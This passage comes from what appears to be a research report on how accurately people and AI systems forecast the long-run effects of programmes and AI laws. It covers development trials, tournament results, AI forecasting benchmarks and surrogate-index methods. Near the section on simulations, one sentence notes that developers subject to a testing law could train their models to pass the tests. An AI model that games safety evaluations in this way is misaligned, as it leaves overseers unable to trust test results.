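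Different effects of the same programme also fade at different rates. In Sierra Leone, the improvement in local public goods, such as drying floors and buildings for settling disputes, showed no detectable decline over seven years. About a third of the gain in economic activity disappeared, and the effect on the committees faded much more. Applying one rate of fading to all of these effects would have been wrong for most of them. A rule that physical structures last would have been more accurate in this case, though one programme is hardly enough to establish it.

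Some late effects depend on events that no one would think to ask about. A forecaster in 2005 would have had no reason to ask how GoBifo would affect communities' responses to Ebola. When the disease reached Sierra Leone in 2014, the government asked communities to pass by-laws and report suspected cases, which an experienced village committee might help them do. GoBifo communities were 4 percentage points more likely to have passed such by-laws. On an index of all their responses to the epidemic, the effect was 0.09 SD, with a standard error of 0.053, so the evidence is only suggestive.

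### Which trials get a late follow-up

These results come from a small and unusual set of trials. Following up a trial after a decade is expensive, and someone has to think it worth the money. Casey and colleagues followed up GoBifo partly because it had done well at first and partly because other researchers had challenged their finding on institutions. They knew of only one other long-run trial of this type of programme, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Its early results were disappointing, and eight years after the launch researchers again found little effect apart from some surviving infrastructure. A promising early result probably makes a follow-up more likely, although the Congo trial was followed up without one.

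That kind of selection can make effects seem to fade when they have not. Suppose many programmes each have a true, lasting effect of 0.2 SD, and their early trials measure it with a standard error of 0.1. If funders pay for a follow-up only where the early estimate was above 0.2, the early estimates in those trials will average about 0.28, because each was too high by chance. The later estimates will average 0.2. The programmes will seem to have lost more than a quarter of their effect, and a forecaster who predicted fading will seem to have been right even though the true effect did not change.

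Selection also affects the benchmarks. If trials with strong early results are more likely to be followed up, predicting "no effect" will be less accurate for this group than for interventions in general. Forecasters who struggled to beat simple rules here might do worse against them on a representative set.

The small number of trials is a more basic limit. Bernard and Schoenegger's 25,980 forecasts are plenty for comparing groups of people who answered the same questions, but they are much less informative about how well people forecast late effects in general, because thousands of them concern the same trial and can all be wrong for the same reason. If a forecaster and a benchmark were equally good, the forecaster would still do better on at least five of seven trials 23% of the time by chance. Long trials are also scarce for testing other methods. *Estimating long-term treatment effects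 without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) used nine to test a statistical way of predicting late effects from early ones.

Seven trials are also too few to show how quickly accuracy falls as the forecast horizon lengthens. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* models this relationship over far longer periods than these trials cover.

The task in both projects was probably easier than real long-run forecasting, because participants already knew about major world events during the period they were forecasting. Bernard's participants could not know what had happened inside each trial after the early results, but they had lived through the COVID-19 pandemic by the time they answered in 2023. The experts on Sierra Leone knew about Ebola when they made their predictions in 2016 and 2017. Someone forecasting at the start of either period would have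 had to allow for such events without knowing which would occur. A legislator voting on an AI law in 2026 is in that position, and will also have to guess how AI itself will change.

The intervention may also change. After 2009, GoBifo gave further grants of $1,300 to 60 of its 118 communities, and it did not choose those 60 at random. Its staff stayed on the government payroll at least until the researchers returned. The second phase cost nearly $3 million, more than the first. The effects measured in 2016 are therefore those of a programme that had been running, at least formally, for over a decade. Legislatures amend laws and agencies change how they enforce them, so forecasting a law's effect in ten years partly means forecasting what later officials will do with it.

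Five of Bernard's seven trials took place in poor countries, as did the village programme, and most of them gave something definite, such as money or training, to identifiable people or places. AI policies are less definite, and fewer of their effects are likely to last as long as a cement floor. The models that a testing law covers in 2026 will probably be out of use well before 2036. Any effect that remains by then would have to come through working habits, institutions and later rules. In Sierra Leone, policymakers' forecasts of that kind of outcome were four times too high, and nearly half of the academics predicted no effect.

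## The record of forecasts about world events and AI progress

Anyone who predicts what a law or research programme will achieve also has to predict the conditions it will operate in. The effect of an AI testing law in 2032 depends on what AI models can do by then, how many companies build them and how much money those companies would lose from a delay. A forecaster who understands the law can still misjudge its effect because one of these predictions was wrong.

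### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Few studies have scored forecasts about states that look decades ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, all of which had come due by 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Some participants specialized in nuclear weapons or in border disputes, and the rest were well-educated generalists.

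On nuclear weapons the specialists were clearly more accurate. On borders they had no advantage. These are the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts, where lower is better:

| Topic | Specialists | Generalists | Predicting "no change" | Predicting the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

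Both groups beat both benchmarks, even though the base rate was the true frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known in 1997.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measured how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that did not. An official who acted against a country whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reached 30% would have acted on 82% of the forecasts for countries that went nuclear and 4% of the forecasts for countries that did not. Pakistan was the only country to go nuclear within five years of a forecast, so the 82% must be nine of the eleven specialists in 1997. A lower threshold would catch more real cases but cause more false alarms.

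Plotting the rate of real cases caught against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold gives a curve. The *area under the curve* is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The nuclear specialists scored 0.98 on their five-year forecasts and 0.97 on their 25-year forecasts, while the generalists' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' scores fell from 0.86 at five years to 0.75 at 25.

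Specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers, average chances of 71% to 75% of doing so within 25 years. Generalists gave them 51% to 54%. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan held tests in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. But the specialists also gave Iran, which did not declare itself a nuclear power, a 52% chance, slightly more than the generalists did.

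Tetlock and colleagues favour an explanation from Treisman, who wrote a commentary on their study. He argues that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone already knows them. A country needs a few things to build a nuclear bomb, including the technology, the money and leaders who think the bomb is worth the sanctions, so a specialist knows what to look for. Borders change for many local reasons, and few people are experts on countries as different as Sri Lanka, Canada and Congo.

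### What made these questions easier than most

The researchers chose these topics to give forecasters "a sporting chance". They wanted things that change slowly and rarely, in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. Slow change is easier to forecast because its causes are often visible long beforehand. For example, a weapons programme under way in 1997 was still a good clue to what would happen in 2006, but nothing visible in 1997 would have helped anyone predict who would be the American president in 2022.

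Low base rates also make it easier to score well. Suppose one of 21 countries acquires nuclear weapons, and four others had looked just as likely to. A forecaster who gives all five the same probability can't tell the serious candidates apart, and would score 0.5 on those five alone. Adding 16 countries like Sweden, which the forecaster gives no chance, raises the area under the curve to (16 + 2)/20, or 0.9. The generalists' 0.89 is therefore less impressive than it looks. The specialists' lead is harder to dismiss, because they still beat the generalists when the researchers counted only the three new nuclear powers and serious suspects such as Iran and Libya.

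Even so, that lead depends on what three countries did and on the absence of a nuclear war. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. Years without a disaster improve the records of people who thought it unlikely, whether they were right about the risk or lucky, and the same will be true of forecasts of AI catastrophe.

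Participants also tended to raise their probabilities too little as the horizon lengthened. If a country has a steady 20% chance of going nuclear in any five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Most people who started from a five-year chance of 10% or more gave lower long-run figures than this formula implies. The formula holds only if the risk stays constant, which it may not, but people could easily make the same mistake when judging a law's effects over both two years and twenty.

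Poast, another commentator on the study, pointed out that knowing Iran has a 30% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons is less useful to officials than knowing how that chance would change if the United States eased its sanctions or threatened an attack. The study did not score any impact forecasts of this kind.

### Why older forecasts are little help

People have published long-range forecasts for decades, but Open Philanthropy found that most couldn't be scored because they were too vague, were too hard to check or included too little information about the forecaster's confidence. One vague forecast about AI, from 1964, predicted that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000.

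Even a well-recorded forecast may not show how accurate people's forecasts could be. Most of the old exercises gave participants little reason to try hard, because the organizers had no definite plan to check the answers and forecasters rarely competed on the same questions. Some studies that did plan a check used scoring rules that reward people for misstating their beliefs. Hardly any studies assigned forecasting methods at random, so a difference in accuracy between two groups could be due to the method, the people or the questions.

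Open Philanthropy also doubted that the better studies resembled its own situation, because its staff write forecasts about grants quickly and often imprecisely. The best-known research on superforecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which most questions had horizons of one to six months. Skill at such questions may not carry over to predicting what AI will be able to do several years from now.

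### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organizers rewarded participants both for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had come due.

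Four of the AI results took nearly everyone by surprise. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened:

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
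| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but they too thought each of these results less likely than not. For the Olympiad, a forecast of 2.3% gets a log score of about −3.8 and one of 8.6% gets −2.5, while a forecast of 50% would have scored −0.7. The four errors in the table are closer to one large error than to four separate ones, because a person who expected language models to improve slowly would have been wrong on all four questions.

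Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts' median forecasts were further from the actual results. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, so adjusting their climate forecasts to correct for that error would have made them less accurate.

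Individual participants comfortably beat a sample of educated members of the public but failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average participant and one more accurate than five-sixths of the others. Weak evidence suggested that the median beat predicting no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. Most participants made the same error about AI, so taking the median could not remove it.

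The organizers had also hoped to learn whose views on humanity's long-term risks to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the people with the best short-run records had agreed that an AI catastrophe was likely, or that it was unlikely, that would have been some reason to side with them.

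That may be partly because there were only 38 questions, many about unlikely events that did not happen, which made it hard to distinguish good forecasters from average ones. But the nuclear forecasts of 1997 show something similar. The specialists who did so well over 25 years gave almost the same chance of nuclear war as everyone else, 29% against 30% within 50 years and 40% against 42% within 100 years. For now, a funder cannot find out how large the risk from AI is by asking whoever has the best record. The next large batch of tournament questions comes due in 2030.

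### Whether AI forecasters are always too slow

The errors in earlier AI forecasts were more mixed. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later found that they had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, participants in a later forecasting tournament on Metaculus, which offered cash prizes, underestimated scores on AI tests but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

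Since early 2025, most errors in forecasts of AI progress have been underestimates. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts, including several of Todd's own, with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, above most others) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
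| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, above most others) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

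The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. In November 2025, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the prize problems by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given that a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

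Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected it to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies erred least, mostly by expecting progress too soon. Developments they predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months. Superforecasters' skill at short-run forecasts of world events was not enough to anticipate the pace of AI progress. AI systems have probably now matched them at such forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

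Many of Todd's own forecasts were too low because of two mistakes. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he added percentage points where he should have multiplied. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in one period, the same rate of progress takes it from 10% to 20% in an equal period, but he had been expecting closer to 12%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

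This tally is limited evidence because Todd chose which forecasts to include, many of them depend on the same underlying pace of progress, and they cover a single period of fast progress. Anyone who habitually expects fast progress will look accurate in such a period. Company leaders also have a financial interest in optimism, and if progress slowed, that optimism would make them the least accurate group. Most forecasters, meanwhile, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

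Some people expected AI to progress faster than it has. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI automating all coding and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described, and they revised this to about 75% in July 2026. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

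People who follow AI closely have also done well on some questions over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, who forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were nearly right on a machine-learning research test, somewhat too high on a programming test, and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

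Late news helped the FrontierMath forecast considerably. The best score had been 2% until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a model called o3 that scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 made before the announcement. People who answered later could start from the new figure. A legislator writing a rule to last ten years will not have such timely information for most of the decade.

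The same forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected the leading companies to reach $16 billion in annual revenue, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Both measures matter when forecasting a law's effect, because revenue influences how hard companies will resist a costly rule and public concern influences how firmly politicians will defend it. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had better data to extrapolate from for test scores than for revenue and public opinion.

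### What an early arrival does to a law's effect

Many proposed AI rules apply only once models reach some level of capability, so their effects depend on when that happens. OpenAI, for example, rates how much its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median forecaster in Epoch AI's analysis gave a 30% chance that this rating would rise from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. Anyone who had timed safeguards to the median forecast would have needed them sooner than planned.

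Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the consequence. Suppose a new law requires outside testing of any model that can carry out AI research unaided, and legislators expect the first such model at the end of 2030. Suppose also that these models bring a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and that testing halves it. Over the six years to the end of 2036, the chance of a catastrophe would be 5.9% without the law and 3.0% with it, so the law's forecast effect is a reduction of 2.9 percentage points.

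If the first such model arrives at the end of 2026 instead, the period of risk lasts ten years. The chance of a catastrophe is then 9.6% without the law and 4.9% with it. The law lowers the chance by 4.7 percentage points instead of the predicted 2.9 because it reduces the risk over more years.

That result requires testers to be ready in 2026. If the agency plans its hiring and tests around 2030 and starts testing only then, the full risk lasts four years. The chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2036 is then 6.8% with the law, 2.8 points lower than without it. The legislators' forecast of a 2.9-point reduction would be almost exactly right, but the remaining risk would be more than twice what they had expected. A rule with a fixed starting date has the same weakness. Illinois's audits, for example, begin in January 2028 regardless of what AI models can do before then.

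## AI systems as forecasters of intervention effects

AI systems now forecast ordinary world events about as well as the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, compares AI systems' probabilities for future events with those of superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, built by the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events and depend less on looking up data. However, the comparison is indirect, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since.

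Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives professionals and AI systems the same questions at nearly the same time. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professionals with the ten best AI systems on 99 questions from early 2026. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team trailed by 20 points, which is equivalent to giving the actual outcome 60% when the professionals gave it 73%. By early 2026 the gap was 1.25 points, equivalent to 60% against 60.8%, which Metaculus could not distinguish from chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points in the next round. Including weaker systems didn't help the AI team, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points. Both comparisons cover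 only state forecasts, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter.

### Forecasting trials from their plans

Vivalt tested impact forecasts directly in a study of economics papers. She collected the researchers' registered plans for 39 papers whose results first became public in 2026. The AI model Claude Opus 5 turned the plans into forecasting questions, and GPT-6 Astra checked the questions. Neither model had access to the papers at that stage. One question was how many percentage points a pricing experiment would add to the share of a shop's visitors who bought something.

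Vivalt matched 5,307 questions to a reported result and kept 1,459 of them, from 36 papers. She dropped the others mainly because she could not convert the result to SD units or because it answered a somewhat different question from the one in the plan. The reviews used to decide which matches to keep did not use the forecasts, so they could not favour questions the models had answered well.

A model that had seen a paper's results in training could recall them instead of forecasting them, so Vivalt tested each model only on papers released after its training data ended. Astra's knowledge cutoff is April 30, 2026, which left 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. The models had no internet access while forecasting. Vivalt searched seminar abstracts, presentation slides and news stories for early disclosures, and excluded a paper if any of its results had come out too soon. She also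 asked the models to report any results they remembered. They reported none for the 39 papers but recognized some from papers she had already excluded, so the check could catch at least some leaks.

Leaked results would make some papers unusually easy to forecast, so Vivalt removed the papers that each model forecast most accurately. Even with up to half the sample removed, each model still beat the average of the remaining papers.

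| Method | Median absolute error (SD) | Mean absolute error (SD) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average of the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| Always predicting zero | not given | not given | 0.040 |

On a school test with a standard deviation of 15 points, Astra's median error would be about 0.8 points. That is small compared with an effect of 0.2 SD (3 points), but almost as large as the average effect in large education trials, 0.06 SD (0.9 points). When effects are that small, a typical error could make a programme that does nothing look useful. Part of the error is noise in the trials, though.

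The 862 questions also came from only 21 papers, and two of these, one on newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and one on American nursing homes, supplied 594 of them. Vivalt gave every paper equal weight so that these two would not dominate, which makes Astra's score an average over 21 papers. The plans for both of the large papers also included results from a small pilot, a legitimate clue that many forecasters would not have. Astra still did better than always predicting zero without the papers whose plans reported pilot findings, with a mean squared error of 0.023 compared with 0.044.

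Behavioural scientists' forecasts of trial results were often less accurate than predicting no effect, but Vivalt did not ask people the same questions she asked the models, so her results don't show how much better the models are. They do suggest that the models' forecasts are less exaggerated than people's. When Astra's forecast was 0.10 SD higher, the measured effect was about 0.086 SD higher on average, which implies cutting its forecasts by roughly 14%. Vivalt recommends cutting human forecasts by about half.

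Newer models were only slightly more accurate than some older ones. On the papers released since May, Claude Opus 4.6, whose training data ended in August 2025, had a mean squared error of 0.023, close to Astra's 0.021. Only GPT-5.1 was much less accurate.

Vivalt also asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from Astra and four other models contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results, close enough to 80% that chance could explain the difference. GPT-5.1 was overconfident, and its ranges contained only 65.3%. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so the width of a model's ranges helps to show which of its forecasts are less reliable.

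A funder hoping for a rare large success could use these ranges to pick interventions with a high upper end. Choosing the top tenth this way, instead of by the average forecast, would change 21% to 40% of the choices, depending on the model. Some of the new choices would be mistakes, because small trials with noisy results also have wider ranges.

### Comparing the models with past trials

Vivalt tested how well a base rate alone predicts a trial's result, using a collection of 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme that she had published in 2020. It includes 47 combinations of programme and outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, with at least three papers each. She left out one paper at a time and predicted its result from the others. The median error was 0.093 SD and the mean squared error was 0.095, more than four times Astra's.

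Much of that gap exists because the older studies found larger effects, which leave room for larger errors. After Vivalt scaled those effects down to match the papers released since May 2026, the benchmark's mean squared error fell to 0.035. Astra's 0.021 was still lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.116). Astra is therefore probably at least as accurate as an average of past trials, and it can make a forecast when there are no past trials to average, as with AI testing laws. Vivalt's comparison doesn't measure how accurate Astra's forecasts are for interventions with no close precedent.

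The study doesn't test whether accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens. The models also often forecast trials that had begun years earlier. For example, Astra, which has a knowledge cutoff of April 2026, forecast the results of an online-worker experiment registered in December 2020. Like the participants in Bernard's study of long-run trials, it had information about major world events in the years between.

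Vivalt chose papers with detailed plans, and the models tended to be more accurate when the plan was longer. A trial plan states who will receive what and how the researchers will measure the result. A bill on AI testing usually leaves such details to agencies and companies, so a forecaster has to guess them too. Two of the 36 papers evaluated policies that were more like laws (school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits), but two papers are too few to show whether models forecast the effects of laws as well as the results of trials.

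In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues used AI models to simulate participants' responses and predicted each experiment's effect from those responses. According to Vivalt, they studied mainly survey experiments in psychology and political science, along with some "megastudies", which test many treatments at once. Surveys suit this method because the treatment is often a short text and the outcome is an answer given minutes later. Simulating a company's response to a law over several years would be much harder.

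### Worlds that researchers can copy

In a simulation, researchers can observe the same case both with and without an intervention, which they can't do in real life. They save the simulated world at some moment, copy it, make one change in the copy, run both versions and compare the results.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests AI forecasts of intervention effects in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. An AI model receives a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts, for example, how much money a civilization will have 30 to 210 turns later. In some copies of the game, the researchers gave a civilization 500 extra gold or changed its government to a republic. They asked for forecasts with and without mentioning the change, then scored both against what happened in the changed game.

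All nine models in the main comparison forecast better, on average, when given information about the change. But in a separate pilot, information about the new government, a republic, made Claude Opus 4.5 much less accurate. Its Brier score rose from 0.169 to 0.360, which is worse than answering 50% every time. With a condition that changed nothing, its score was 0.165, so the word "if" did not cause the drop in accuracy. Lee and colleagues don't explain why the pilot's result differed so much from the main comparison. The model may have greatly overestimated the republic's effect.

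Chance also affects these scores. If each version of the game runs only once, a lucky battle in one of them can look like an effect of the intervention. Lee and colleagues suggest running the same starting position many times and scoring forecasts against how often each outcome occurs.

Their game also shows that accuracy can fall at longer horizons, though only for state forecasts by models that are now about a year old. The nine models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.264 at 210 turns, and their errors on numerical questions grew almost fivefold. Forecasts of bad outcomes were especially poor. In a related analysis, one model estimated the amount of money that a civilization had a 10% chance of falling below. At the longest horizons, about half of the results were below its estimates.

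### Call centres and the size of effects

A second simulation is closer to the decisions organizations make. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) used real call records to simulate call centres for 14 fictional banks. Ten AI models forecast the effects of the same changes, such as removing two members of staff or adding an AI voice agent that answers some calls. To limit the influence of chance, the researchers ran the call centre with and without each change on the same 200 sequences of calls.

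The nine models that completed enough runs all forecast far better than a rule that always predicts no effect. On average, each also got the direction of every effect right, including some that were not obvious. For example, coaching the staff made more callers hang up, because it took staff off the phones. But all nine models overstated the size of three effects.

| Change | Effect in the simulation | Models' average forecasts |
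|---|---|---|
| AI assistance for staff | Calls 8.6 seconds shorter | 9.0 to 12.6 seconds shorter |
| Offering to call people back | Waits 0.2 seconds shorter | 1.1 to 5.4 seconds shorter |
| AI voice agent | Repeat calls up 0.10 percentage points | Up 0.46 to 0.58 percentage points |

The forecasts overstated the effect of AI assistance by 5% to 47%. They were about five times too high for the voice agent and 5.5 to 27 times too high for callbacks. Errors of that size can reverse a decision, because a change that is worth its price if it saves five seconds per caller may waste money if it saves a fifth of a second.

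Siddiqui and Perera suggest that sales material may have misled the models, which could request vendors' figures that were up to about six times too high. They have not tested this by removing the material. Sales material would not easily explain the forecasts for the voice agent, because repeat calls are a drawback and a vendor has no reason to exaggerate them.

Another possibility is that the simulation is wrong. The call records date from 1999 to 2003, before AI voice agents existed, so the researchers had to assume how such an agent would affect calls. They used published figures where they could and wide ranges where nobody had measured the effect. When models from several companies all predict more repeat calls than the simulation produces, their forecasts may be closer to the truth than the assumption is. Siddiqui and Perera describe a case at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which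 announced in July 2025 that a voice bot would replace 45 jobs. The bank reversed its decision in August, after the staff union reported rising call volumes.

The models also never explicitly advised a bank to keep its current operations, even at two banks where no available plan reliably did better.

Siddiqui and Perera tested whether skill in the simulation carries over to real organizations by having 12 models forecast the effects of 33 real changes, such as software teams adopting AI coding tools. The models ranked very similarly on the real changes and in the simulation, with a correlation of 0.92 and a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.92. An organization could therefore use such a simulation to choose a forecaster even if some of the simulation's effect sizes are wrong. Part of the agreement between the rankings comes from how well each model estimated its own uncertainty, so the agreement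 is weaker evidence that the models best at estimating effects in the simulation are also the best at estimating real effects.

It is hard to disguise past cases so that AI models don't recognise them. In an early check, at least one model identified the source of 37 of the 38 cases the researchers were considering. The researchers then disguised most of the cases more heavily and set aside 29 model-case pairs because the model seemed to know the outcome. Recognition will be harder to prevent in tests that use past technology laws, because those laws are much more famous than a call centre's staffing changes.

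Simulations also leave out any response their makers did not build in. Freeciv's computer-controlled opponents follow fixed rules, and the simulated bank staff never resign or join a union. Developers subject to an AI testing law could delay a release, lobby for exemptions or train their models to pass the tests. A simulation of the law would need a number for each of these responses, and finding those numbers would be much of the forecaster's task.

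### Questions that begin with "if"

People who want advice on a policy often ask for a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 if a testing law passes. Several companies already offer AI forecasts of this kind. But Alexander (2026), who spoke to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them around late 2025. The systems did not seem to fully understand the conditional questions.

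That result may already be out of date. The newer models in Vivalt's study did well on questions about the effects of interventions, though the detailed trial plans may have made those questions easier. The experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement. They thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but declined to guess whether they were better or worse than an average smart person.

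Even an accurate conditional forecast may not measure a law's effect, because the events that lead a legislature to pass the law may also change the risk of an accident. Forecasters might address this by making a separate forecast for every combination of the other relevant factors, then comparing cases that differ only in whether the law passes. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, too many for a panel of people but manageable for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

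AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, just as people have, which further weakens their forecasts about AI policy. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

The Forecasting Research Institute is working on a new experiment to measure how well AI systems answer conditional questions, with results due in a few months. The institute is using the game Freeciv to study causal questions, since researchers can see what a change in the game caused.

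## Estimating late effects from early outcomes

Once a trial has early results, researchers can estimate its late effects from data instead of relying only on a forecaster's judgement. Medical researchers have long done this. They can estimate how an operation affects life expectancy by measuring how much it shrinks tumours and combining that with what they know about how tumour size relates to survival. Tumour size is a *surrogate outcome*, an early, measurable result that stands in for the late one.

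Technology companies face the same problem over shorter periods. Most of their experiments last two weeks or less, although they mainly want to know the long-term effect of a change. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes the simplest solution, which is to use the early effect on a measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, as the estimate of the long-run effect on that measure. This method works badly when effects fade or when the late outcome depends on several early ones.

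### How the surrogate index works

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early outcomes into a single prediction of the late outcome. The method needs two datasets. One comes from a trial that has recorded the early outcomes but not the late one. The other covers different people and records both early and late outcomes, but need not show who received the intervention.

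Suppose a school district assigns 12-year-olds to small or ordinary classes by lottery and wants to know how class size affects the share who finish secondary school. The outcome won't be known for years, so the district first uses the records of older pupils to estimate how test scores at 12 predict finishing school. Say a pupil's predicted chance of finishing, in per cent, is 45 + 0.3 × the maths score + 0.2 × the reading score.

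The district then applies this rule to both groups in the trial. Pupils in ordinary classes average 50 on each test, which gives a predicted 70% who finish school. Pupils in small classes average 54 in maths and 53 in reading, which gives 71.8%. The difference, 1.8 percentage points, is the estimated effect of small classes on the share who finish school.

The lottery makes the two groups comparable, but the estimate depends on two further assumptions. The first is that test scores predict finishing school in the same way for the pupils in the trial as for the older pupils. The second, called *surrogacy*, is that small classes affect whether pupils finish school only through their test scores. If so, among pupils with the same scores and background, knowing who had been in a small class would not help the district predict who will finish.

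The estimate is wrong if small classes also change the share of pupils who finish school in a way that doesn't affect test scores. If small classes make pupils more persistent, and this raises the share by another 2 points, the true effect is 3.8 points, more than twice the estimate. If the district instead pays for small classes by dismissing the counsellors who keep struggling pupils in school, and this lowers the share by 3 points, the true effect is −1.2 points, but the estimate is still +1.8.

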